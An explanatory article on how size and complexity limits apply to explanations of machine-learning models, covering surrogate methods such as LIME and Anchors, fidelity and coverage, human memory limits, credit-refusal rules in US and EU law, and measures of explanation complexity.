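# Size and complexity limits on explanations of trained models

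## What is being explained, and with what

A size limit caps how much an explanation may contain, for example six weighted words or a decision tree at most four questions deep. Researchers apply such limits when they explain trained models, the programs that machine learning produces by fitting a function to examples. The fitted function often has far more parts than a person can follow, so people who need to judge the model's decisions may instead receive a smaller stand-in that approximates what the model does. Researchers study how small the stand-in must be for people to use it, and how much of the model's behaviour it then gets wrong.

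In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a model of 400 decision trees to predict which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out bad, meaning late payment or default. They explained one of its predictions with a single rule: if the applicant's FICO score (an American credit rating) is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan.

The trained model is f, an input such as one loan application is x, and the output is f(x). A post-hoc explanation is an account of f's behaviour produced after training, without changing f. Many post-hoc explanations are themselves small models. A surrogate g is a simpler model built to imitate f and shown to people in its place.

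### The forms explanations take

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses the made-up example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, whose loan the model refuses. The example is useful for comparing the main forms of explanation.

- A weighted sum assigns a number to each fact about the applicant and adds the numbers up. For the clerk it might start at 0.40, add 0.35 for the low income and 0.15 for the low age, and reach a 0.90 probability of refusal.
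- A rule lists conditions under which the output holds. Guidotti and colleagues give this one: if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, refuse.
- A decision tree asks questions in sequence, and each answer determines the next question. In their tree, an applicant over 25 with an income above 1,500 gets the loan, while the clerk's path runs through age, job and income to a refusal.
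- A list of important features names the inputs that mattered, perhaps in order: income, age, job.
- Prose puts the reason in sentences: "Your income is too low for an applicant of your age and occupation."

Different methods can give quite different explanations of the same decision. Guidotti and colleagues (2018) ran three methods on a prediction for one applicant in a German credit dataset. Their own method, LORE, fits a small decision tree to artificial cases near the applicant and reads a rule off it. The rule's conditions were a credit amount above 836, owned housing, no other debtors and a "critical account" in the credit history. The Anchors rule had only two conditions, the same credit history and a loan duration of at most 18 months. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), returned a weighted sum in which duration had a weight of 0.11,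 so a longer loan would on average have moved the output by 0.11 towards the other class. The two rules share only one condition, but both can be true because more than one set of conditions may be sufficient for the same output.

### Explaining a model, or training a simpler one

A short decision tree can also be the model itself. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, separate the two routes. A bank can train a small tree and lend by it, in which case anyone who reads the tree reads the actual decision procedure. Or the bank can keep its 400 trees for the decisions and show people a small tree that imitates them. Imitation works with whatever technique currently performs best, but the explanation then differs from the way the system operates, and Weld and Bansal ask how a user can know that it conceals nothing important. (Whether the bank should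 simply lend by the small tree is a separate argument, mostly about accuracy.)

A surrogate can agree with the model without agreeing with the truth. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation based on theological words would have looked more sensible but misdescribed the model.

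### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers one prediction and inputs close to it, while a global explanation covers every input. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents an early global surrogate, a decision tree. Its algorithm, TREPAN, queries a trained neural network and grows the tree from the network's outputs.

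LIME, Anchors and LORE are all local. They assume, as Guidotti and colleagues state explicitly, that the boundary between "grant" and "refuse" may be arbitrarily complicated over all applicants but is probably simple near any one applicant. A comparison by Guidotti and colleagues gives this assumption some support. On a dataset of criminal-risk scores, a single tree for all test cases was 12 levels deep and matched the model on about 90% of cases. Separate local trees averaged under 5 levels and matched it on about 94%. But each case needs its own tree, so a reader who wants to understand the whole model has many small trees to read. To address the same problem with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a few representative predictions with their explanations.

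They also remark that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but that holds only if the surrogate matches the model on every input. A surrogate that matches the model on 95% of applicants could still differ from it on every applicant under 21.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation agrees with the trained model on a stated set of inputs. For a surrogate, the usual definition starts from expected disagreement:

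$$\text{disagreement}(f, g; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), g(x))\big]$$

Here D is a distribution of inputs, and the loss ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are on one input. If ℓ is 1 when f and g give different answers and 0 when they agree, the formula gives the share of inputs on which they differ. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such definitions, includes a version that uses this expected loss directly, so lower is better. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* subtracts the expected loss from 1, so higher is better. Under this second convention, a tree that matches the model on 930 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 0.93.

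A fidelity figure means very little without its D. Suppose f and g agree on every applicant over 25 and on half of the younger ones. At a branch where 10% of applicants are 25 or under, fidelity is 0.95. At a branch beside a university, where 80% of applicants are 25 or under, the same f and g have a fidelity of 0.60.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found such a gap in practice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types. They then simplified the network's attention mechanism, which determines how much each position in the string draws on the others, by compressing some of its internal vectors to as few as four dimensions. The simplified version matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on strings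 whose bracket structure had occurred in training. On strings with new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from the original's. By contrast, another simplification, which forced all attention onto a single position, slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested strings.

These were simplifications of the insides of tiny networks, so the gaps may not be the same size in a surrogate for a loan model. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in larger models that completed computer code. *Position* (2026) warns more generally that explanations validated only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding.

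Feature lists need a different test, because a list gives no output to compare with f(x). Subhash and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to alter the input and see how the model's output changes. For the clerk, a researcher could replace the income with a baseline value and see whether the refusal disappears. The reverse test keeps the income, replaces everything else with baseline values and checks whether the refusal remains. Subhash and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the baseline, so researchers need to state which one they used as well.

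### Coverage

Coverage is the share of inputs for which an explanation is meant to hold. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues define it for a rule A, where A(z) is 1 if the input z meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[A(z)]$$

Ribeiro and colleagues pair coverage with precision, the probability that the model gives the same output for another input that meets the rule's conditions. If 30 of every 100 applicants have a FICO score of 649 or lower, the loan rule has a coverage of 0.30. If the model predicts a bad loan for 97% of those applicants, the rule's precision is 0.97. Precision is fidelity measured only on the inputs the rule covers. An anchor has to reach a set precision, 0.95 in their experiments, with high probability. Among the rules that do, they prefer the one with the largest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) uses the same definitions.

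Coverage can take a lot of computation, and *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, since shorter rules tend to cover more.

A rule's conditions specify which inputs it applies to. A local weighted sum has no such conditions, so a reader may apply it to inputs where it fails. But rules with clear conditions can still conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports a rerun of the Anchors experiments on loans, income and reoffending, which found conflicts between overlapping rules in every combination of dataset and model. An input in such an overlap meets the conditions of two rules that give different outputs.

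### Interpretable representations and the LIME objective

The trained model may work on inputs that mean nothing to a reader, such as long vectors of numbers that encode words, so an explanation needs its own units. An interpretable representation is the set of human-readable units in which a surrogate is written. LIME uses the presence or absence of each word in a text, or of each patch of similar pixels in an image. For a loan the units might be yes-or-no facts such as "income at most 900". The interpretable version of an input x is a string of zeros and ones, written x′.

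The units an explanation is built from limit what it can express, whatever its length. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of image patches can explain that label, because the tone is in all of them.

With these pieces in place, LIME defines the explanation of a prediction as the solution to a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{g \in G} \big[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\big]$$

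- G is the family of candidate surrogates, for example all weighted sums or all decision trees, and g is one member of it.
- π_x(z) measures how close another input z is to x. It defines what "local" means.
- L(f, g, π_x) measures how badly g imitates f near x. For weighted sums, LIME uses the squared difference between the two outputs, with nearby inputs counting for more.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum.
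- The g with the lowest total is the explanation that the reader sees. Ribeiro and colleagues write it ξ(x).

To estimate L, LIME makes altered copies of the input, queries the model on each, weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a small model to the outputs. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post that accompanies the paper, uses the example sentence "I hate this movie", whose altered copies include "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". The post also shows a six-word explanation of a prediction by a forest of 500 trees. The forest gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.31, and the post reports that the forest's output was close to that.

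Ribeiro and colleagues describe Ω as a measure of "complexity (as opposed to interpretability)". Anyone can compute Ω(g) from g alone, but whether g is interpretable depends on the reader. They suggest that machine learning practitioners may cope with a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while laypeople would prefer a few weighted features. They ask that Ω(g) be low enough for humans to interpret g, but the formula doesn't determine how low that is. In their experiments, they pick a maximum number of features, K, and use an approximate procedure called K-LASSO to find a weighted sum of at most K features.

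### Four quantities

Size, like Ω, is a number computed from the explanation itself. Comprehensibility is how well a given person can use the explanation for a given task, and it can be measured only from that person's performance. Fidelity is how closely the explanation agrees with the model over a specified distribution of inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the explanation is meant to hold.

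Researchers often judge how comprehensible an explanation is by its size. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early account of anchors, uses a rule's length as a proxy for the reader's effort. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as cognitive effort, but observe that the formulas in the literature measure size in various ways.

A surrogate's size, coverage, ease of use and fidelity can diverge widely. Suppose a model refuses 30% of applicants, and the surrogate is a decision tree with no questions that answers "grant" for everyone. This tree is as small as possible, covers every applicant, and gives an answer any reader can work out instantly. But its fidelity is 0.70, because it disagrees with the model about every applicant the model refuses.

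## Why an explanation for people needs a size limit

A decision tree with no questions is too small to explain much about a model. An explanation can also be too large, and the usual argument for a size limit goes like this:

1. An explanation has to let a person do something, such as check a decision or contest it.
2. People can read, hold in mind and work through only so much.
3. If size doesn't matter, the model's own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are a perfect explanation of the model, although nobody can use them.
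4. So an explanation for people needs a limit on its size, though a small explanation may still be useless.

The argument is mostly sound, but the limit it supports is looser than a fixed number of words or features.

### What people use explanations for

People can measure a model's accuracy without understanding the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that they also want an explanation when test accuracy leaves out something they care about. One of its examples is a model of the risk of death from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have caught the problem, while testing accuracy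 on similar data would have missed it.

The amount of explanation a person needs depends on the task. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several tasks, including verification (checking that an output is consistent with the input and the explanation) and counterfactual reasoning (working out which changes to the input would change the output). For the 22-year-old clerk, the rule with an income limit of 900 is enough to verify the refusal. It isn't enough to work out how to get the loan, because at an income of 1,000 this rule would no longer apply, but another rule might still lead to a refusal.

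Some people may want an explanation that they don't plan to use for a task. Lipton acknowledges that a person might feel more at ease with a model they understand. This reassurance doesn't require a size limit, because a long document can reassure someone who never finishes it. The argument for a size limit therefore applies only to explanations that somebody intends to use.

### How much a person can hold in mind

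The best-known evidence of a limit comes from experiments on immediate memory, in which people hear a list once and repeat it back. In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the psychologist George Miller describes one by Hayes, who had lists read aloud at one item per second. People could repeat about nine binary digits but only about five one-syllable English words. Miller estimates that a random word carries about 10 bits, so the five words carried about 50 bits and the nine digits only 9. He concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

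Later estimates are lower. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* reports that in 2001 Nelson Cowan summarised data that put the limit at 4 ± 1 items when people get little help from long-term memory or grouping. The limit also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people recalled around eight digits and close to six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. Whether the limit applies to individual words or to chunks also depends on the experiment. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes two studies by Chen and Cowan. When people had to recall a list in strict order, the total number of words seemed to set the limit. When the experimenters prevented silent rehearsal, people recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

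These numbers don't directly give a maximum size for explanations. Hayes's listeners couldn't look back at the list, but someone with an explanation on paper can look back at it. With a pencil, they could add up fifty weights while remembering only a running total. Memory span matters more when people have to apply an explanation without seeing it or consider several parts of it together. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Narayanan and colleagues take his work as a reason to expect some capacity limit, but they leave it to experiments to determine how sparse an explanation should be.

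Training also changes how much a person can fit into a chunk. Someone learning telegraph code hears each dot and dash separately at first, then letters, then words. Miller reports an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to rename groups of binary digits, such as 101 as 5. His 20 subjects could repeat about 9 binary digits before the lesson, and all of them could repeat more after five or ten minutes of study, though the gain was smaller than Smith had expected. He then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40. Similarly, a loan officer may take in "thin credit file" as one item, while an applicant would need a paragraph of explanation.

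One reader may find a text much harder than another does, so a limit set in words or bits will be too strict for some experts. But experts still have a limit, even though it is higher. Smith needed a lot of practice to recall 40 binary digits, and a large model contains billions.

### How much a person can work through

When people can look at an explanation while they use it, time is usually the main limit on its size. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person given the input and the model's parameters can, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. The same standard can apply to a surrogate model.

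Lipton points out that this standard may have two versions, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for a single output. The two can differ greatly for a decision tree, since a full tree twelve questions deep contains 4,095 questions, but the reader answers only twelve of them for any one applicant. A weighted sum with 1,000 non-zero weights takes up to 1,000 multiplications per applicant when the facts are all numbers, so the two versions give about the same result.

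Lipton denies that linear models, rules or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a large enough example of any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly argues that even if each rule is simple, a person can't work out a decision in their head from a very large number of them.

Lipton calls the word "reasonable" subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is narrow enough to rule out billions of weights but much too wide to help anyone choose between 5 features and 50.

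Researchers can test whether a given person can work out a model's output, but there is no set protocol for this, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). One earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the output of a linear model, while the 2020 paper used multiple-choice questions about the output of a formula.

### The model as its own explanation

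Some of the reasoning above would be unnecessary if high fidelity were enough to make a good explanation. The LIME objective makes it clear why it isn't. Without the complexity term Ω(g), only the disagreement L counts. If the candidate surrogates include the model f itself, then

$$\mathcal{L}(f, f, \pi_x) = 0$$

and no surrogate can do better than a copy of the model.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, work through what this would mean for a reader. They count a text as a completely faithful explanation if a fixed program can use it to compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. The source code and published weights of an open language model meet this definition. To estimate how long the weights would take to read, Suzuki and Wang start from an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, at 4.6 characters a word. Their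 annual total works out if each character takes 7 bits to store and the reader never stops:

$$238 \times 4.6 \times 7 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \approx 4 \text{ billion bits a year}$$

A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. Suzuki and Wang describe a model of this size as extremely small by the standards of 2026, yet reading it nonstop would take about seven years. Memorising it would be even less feasible. The record they cite for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, so the model's weights are about 120,000 times as long.

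The estimate of seven years is probably too low. English is predictable, so a reader takes in fewer than 7 bits of new information per character, and people would presumably read arbitrary digits more slowly than prose. A reader who finished would still have to work out what the numbers do. But the argument depends on the model being large. If a bank decides loans with a three-question decision tree, it can hand over the tree itself as the explanation.

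Requiring explanations to use units that people understand would also exclude the weights, but it isn't enough without a limit on size. A table that lists every possible applicant with the model's decision would meet that requirement. Each row is easy to read, and the table matches the model's decision for every applicant. But if the bank describes applicants by 10 yes-or-no facts, the table has 1,024 rows, and with 30 facts it has over a billion.

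If a long text is very regular, a size limit could apply to a short equivalent instead. Suzuki and Wang consider the string "01" repeated a million times, which is two million characters long but easy for anyone to understand. They argue that a text this regular has a very short equivalent, in this case a one-line program that prints it.

This reply works well for plain repetition, but a shorter version isn't always easier to use. A few lines of code can take millions of steps to run, and Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their measure of complexity leaves out running time. A reader without a computer may find a long table of results more useful than a short program that generates it.

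### A limit on what the reader has to process

People often don't have to read the whole explanation, though the argument so far assumes they do. Narayanan and colleagues note that people find sets of rules fairly easy to use for a particular case because they can scan for the rule that applies. An applicant could use a book of 10,000 rules if a good index led to the right one, and a book of 20,000 would be little harder to use.

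The total does matter for other questions. To find out whether any of the 10,000 rules uses an applicant's postcode, a person has to read them all or search them with software. If they use software, they need to understand its output and have some reason to trust it. An applicant who hires an expert similarly relies on the expert's summary. The applicant could instead query the model directly, changing one fact at a time, but 30 yes-or-no facts have over a billion combinations, so they would see only a small sample of the model's behaviour.

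The argument therefore shows that people need a limit on the material they have to process for their task, including search results and summaries. The whole explanation needs a limit only if the task requires all of it. This conclusion is weaker than the four-step argument suggests, but it still rules out treating a list of a model's 7 billion weights as an explanation for people.

A size limit doesn't imply that shorter is always better. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable, but there could still be a size beyond which people can't cope. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, and necessity is all they need to use it as a stand-in when they prove a limit on what explanations can achieve. A one-line formula full of undefined symbols would satisfy almost any length limit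 and still mean nothing to most people.

Different readers also need different limits. At 238 words a minute, an applicant who spends ten minutes on a refusal letter can read at most 2,380 words, while an auditor with a 40-hour week can read about 570,000. These figures only count reading time, so the amount either person could use is lower. The auditor may also know the technical terms and have search software. The applicant mainly needs to understand one decision, while the auditor may have to find out how the model treats everyone.

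### Four reasons for refusing credit

US credit rules include guidance on how many reasons are useful to an applicant. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but doesn't fix how many. It adds that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

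Four reasons is therefore a recommended limit, not a strict one. A lender that uses a credit scoring system must disclose every principal reason for a refusal, so a lender with five should apparently disclose all five. The reasons must also accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. If the advice on length conflicts with the duty of accuracy, accuracy seems to take priority.

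Under the commentary, a lender may choose the reasons by any of several methods. In one, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant scores 5 points for length of residence, where those applicants average 20, and 12 for income, where they average 15. Length of residence comes first because its shortfall is larger.

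The resulting explanation can be very short. Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The applicant then knows which factor mattered but not how many years would have been enough. Lenders must disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as in the CFPB's example, "age of automobile". They don't have to check whether applicants understand the notice, and the commentary cites no experiment to support the number four.

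The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, uses a similar number. A lender that uses a credit score in refusing a loan must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant's credit report. Listing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty under Regulation B, because they may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing the loan.

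The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, the amendments concern disparate impact (rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group), discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programmes. The CFPB's online commentary still included the advice about four reasons in late August 2026.

### Concise explanations in European law

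European data protection law requires explanations to be concise, though it has no equivalent of the four reasons. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient.

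The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this short explanation didn't enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The information she received also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

A second Austrian court had to decide what the company should disclose, and it appointed an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

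The Court of Justice instead held that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough, the Court held. It also held that the complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. In effect, the ruling means that a company can't offer the model itself as the explanation if the reader can't use it.

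The Court based this on people's right to contest certain automated decisions, which they can't exercise effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For CK, that might mean telling her which changes in her data would have raised her score enough to get the contract.

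The judgment sets no maximum length and doesn't require companies to test explanations on readers. It leaves a national court to decide whether a particular explanation is intelligible, and a judge may find a text clear when an applicant doesn't. Conciseness can also make errors harder to detect. The Austrian court that appointed the expert believed that only the longer list of information would let anyone verify what the company had told CK.

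European law partly deals with this by letting some readers see more than others. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A judge may therefore examine a formula far too complex to serve as CK's explanation.

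## Ways to measure the complexity of an explanation

A limit on the size of an explanation g has the form

$$\Omega(g) \le K$$

where Ω is a complexity measure, like the one in the LIME objective, and K is the complexity bound, the highest value that Ω(g) may take. The choice of Ω matters as much as the choice of K, because the larger of two explanations under one measure can be the smaller under another.

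Which of two surrogates is simpler can depend on how complexity is measured. For example, one surrogate for a bank's loan model might be a weighted sum with five non-zero weights, for income, age, savings, debt and years at the current address. The reader multiplies each figure by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts a refusal if the total is above zero. Another might be a decision tree three questions deep, with seven questions that each compare income or age with a threshold. The tree is simpler by number of features, because it uses two and the sum uses five. But it takes more to write down, with seven thresholds and eight leaves compared with the sum's six numbers.

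### Counts of parts

For a weighted sum, the usual measure is the number of non-zero weights:

$$\Omega(g) = |\{i : w_i \neq 0\}|$$

A weight of 0.0001 adds as much to this count as a weight of 10, and a weight of 0.48317 adds as much as 0.5. The count also doesn't reflect whether the weights are fixed. Some neural networks produce a weighted sum whose weights change with the input, and five weights that change from one applicant to the next are presumably harder to learn than five fixed ones. For such networks, Subhash and colleagues describe measuring the difference between the model's actual rate of change at an input and the rate it would have if its weights at that input stayed constant. The difference is zero for an ordinary weighted sum.

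The complexity of a decision tree can be measured by its depth, which is the number of questions on its longest path, or by its number of leaves, which are the points where paths end. A tree with eight leaves can be three questions deep, like the one above, or seven questions deep if each question splits off a single leaf. The deeper tree can still require fewer questions on average if few applicants follow its longest path. For example, if half of the remaining applicants reach a leaf at each question, the average applicant answers about two questions, compared with three in the balanced tree. This average depends on the distribution of applicants, as fidelity does.

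Subhash and colleagues list several ways researchers have measured the complexity of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. These include the number of rules, the number of conditions in the longest "if" part, the total number of conditions and the number of repeated features. Ten rules with one condition each have the same total number of conditions as one rule with ten, but there are ten times as many rules and the longest is a tenth as long. Someone checking a single refusal may find the relevant short rule quickly, but would have to confirm all ten conditions of the long one.

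Even a count of conditions needs a precise definition. Subhash and colleagues give "age ≥ 50" as an example of one predicate, but they also describe a count in which the feature, the operator and the value are separate predicates. The rule for the 22-year-old clerk (age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900) would have a size of three under the first count and nine under the second, so it would meet a limit of five only under the first.

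### Entropy of attribution shares

An explanation can list five features and still be mostly about one of them. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure how evenly an explanation spreads importance over the features. If the explanation gives feature i an attribution of a_i, the feature's share is

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |a_j|}$$

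and the complexity of the explanation is the entropy of the shares:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Features with a share of zero contribute nothing to the entropy. The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the importance, and it reaches its maximum, ln d, if all d features have equal shares. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

Suppose one explanation gives income a share of 0.9 and four other features 0.025 each, while another gives income and age 0.5 each. Their entropies are

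$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 4 \times 0.025 \ln 0.025 \approx 0.09 + 0.37 = 0.46$$

$$-2 \times 0.5 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$$

The explanation with five features therefore has a lower entropy than the one with two. Raising e to the power of the entropy converts it back into a number of features. By this measure, the five-feature explanation is as concentrated as one with about 1.6 equally important features.

The task determines whether the count or the entropy gives the better ranking. An applicant who wants the main reason for a refusal can read "income" and ignore the rest. Someone who has to calculate the output needs every term, and the entropy can badly understate how much work that takes. A list with one share of 0.95 and fifty shares of 0.001 contains 51 features, but its entropy is 0.39, lower than either example above.

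The formula also discards the sign and the scale of the attributions. If income counts towards a refusal and age counts equally strongly against it, the entropy is the same as when both count towards it. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method attributes everything to the first of two features, (−1, 0), and another attributes everything to the second, (0, 1). Both explanations have zero entropy, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum of ln 2. Averaging several explanations to reduce noise may therefore produce a more complex one. To avoid this, Bhatt and colleagues search for combinations whose entropy is no higher than that of any of the originals.

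Entropy is easy to compute for any explanation that assigns one number to each feature, which a decision tree doesn't do by itself. Subhash and colleagues caution that entropy may not match how people think of complexity.

They also describe a measure called effective complexity, which counts only as many features as the model's output seems to depend on. Someone takes the k most important features in the explanation, holds them fixed and varies the others. The effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps the expected change in the output below a tolerance ε:

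$$k^* = \min\{k : \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), f(x'))] < \varepsilon\}$$

Here x′ has the same values as x for the top k features, and its other features vary. If the clerk is still almost always refused when only the job changes, but not when age or income changes, then k* is 2. This number depends on the model as well as the explanation, so it mixes size with fidelity. Retraining the bank's model could change the effective complexity of a list even if the list stayed the same.

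### The work needed for one prediction

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to get from an input to an output. They intended the count as a proxy for the work a person would do in their head or with a calculator, and hoped to use it to compare models of different types. To get the count, they rewrote the prediction code of standard models in plain Python and traced each low-level instruction. They kept separate totals for arithmetic operations and boolean operations, which have a true-or-false result.

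In one of their trees, an input that passes five questions takes 17 operations, and an input that passes ten takes 32. Each question costs three operations: the program fetches a value from memory, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. The last leaf costs two more, so the total for a path of d questions is

$$3d + 2$$

For the loan tree, with its paths of three questions, this gives 11 operations. A person who looks at a drawing of the tree can see where the leaves are, so they only need to make three comparisons. The five-weight sum requires five multiplications and five additions, including the constant, and then a comparison with zero. By this measure the tree is much less work, about three steps compared with eleven. (Slack and colleagues' 11 operations for the tree aren't comparable with the 11 steps for the sum, because they include the program's bookkeeping.)

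The work of computing a weighted sum also depends on its inputs. If all five features are yes-or-no facts, the reader doesn't have to multiply anything and only adds up at most five weights and the constant.

An operation count belongs to a procedure, and the same surrogate can have a quick procedure and a slow one. In Slack and colleagues' worksheet for logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), participants first worked out the total t. They then calculated

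$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.7^{-t}}$$

and answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. But the result is at least 0.5 exactly when t is at least zero. A reader who notices this can skip the last calculation, which is probably the hardest one on the page.

The count also treats all operations of one type as equal, so multiplying 200 by 0.5 adds as much to it as multiplying 218 by 0.26. And since it covers only a single input, it doesn't measure how much there is to read in total.

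Slack and colleagues mention an older measure, cyclomatic complexity, that does cover the whole program. McCabe introduced it in 1976, and it counts the independent paths through a program. The loan tree, written as nested "if" statements, has a cyclomatic complexity of 8. The sum, written as one formula followed by a test of the total, has a cyclomatic complexity of 2, and would still have that value if the formula had a thousand weights.

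### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

Weights, leaves and operations are different units. Description length offers a common one, because it is the number of bits needed to write an explanation down in a fixed code. Suppose a code uses 5 bits to name one of 32 features, 8 bits for any number and 1 bit for the answer at a leaf. A full tree of known depth needs no extra bits for its shape. The two loan surrogates then have these lengths:

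$$\text{sum: } 5 \times (5 + 8) + 8 = 73 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{tree: } 7 \times (5 + 8) + 8 = 99 \text{ bits}$$

The tree is now the larger of the two, even though it uses fewer features and takes less work. But a different code can reverse the order. Thresholds such as "income above 1,500" may need much less precision than weights. With 4 bits for each threshold and 16 bits for each weight and the constant, the tree takes 71 bits and the sum takes 121. A bound in bits is therefore meaningful only for a specified code.

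Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to remove this dependence on the code by considering every possible program. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines it for an explanation g as the length of the shortest program that computes g on a universal computer U:

$$K_U(g) = \min\{|p| : U(p, x) = g(x) \text{ for all } x\}$$

Rao treats an explanation as interpretable at level k if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most k bits. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions qualify, because there are no more than that many programs of k bits or fewer. For k = 10, the limit is 2,047 functions.

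Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the correct value for every function. If such a program existed, a slightly longer program could use it to search all possible tables of loan decisions in order of size and output the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. But this search program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the complexity of the table it outputs would also be far below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

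Any program that computes g still gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Rao finds such limits for several families. A linear model with n features needs on the order of n log n bits, and a tree with |T| nodes needs on the order of |T| log |T|. Rao calls these figures approximations, and a particular tree can be much simpler than its figure suggests. For example, a very short program can replace a thousand-node tree whose leaves all output "grant".

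The choice of computer also matters. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that

$$|K_U(g) - K_V(g)| \le c$$

for every g. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates between the two computers' languages. As Rao notes, it becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions. Explanations for people are short, though. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, the constant is over a hundred times the length of the five-weight sum in the code above. A limit of, say, 100 bits of Kolmogorov complexity could then admit the sum on one computer and exclude it on another.

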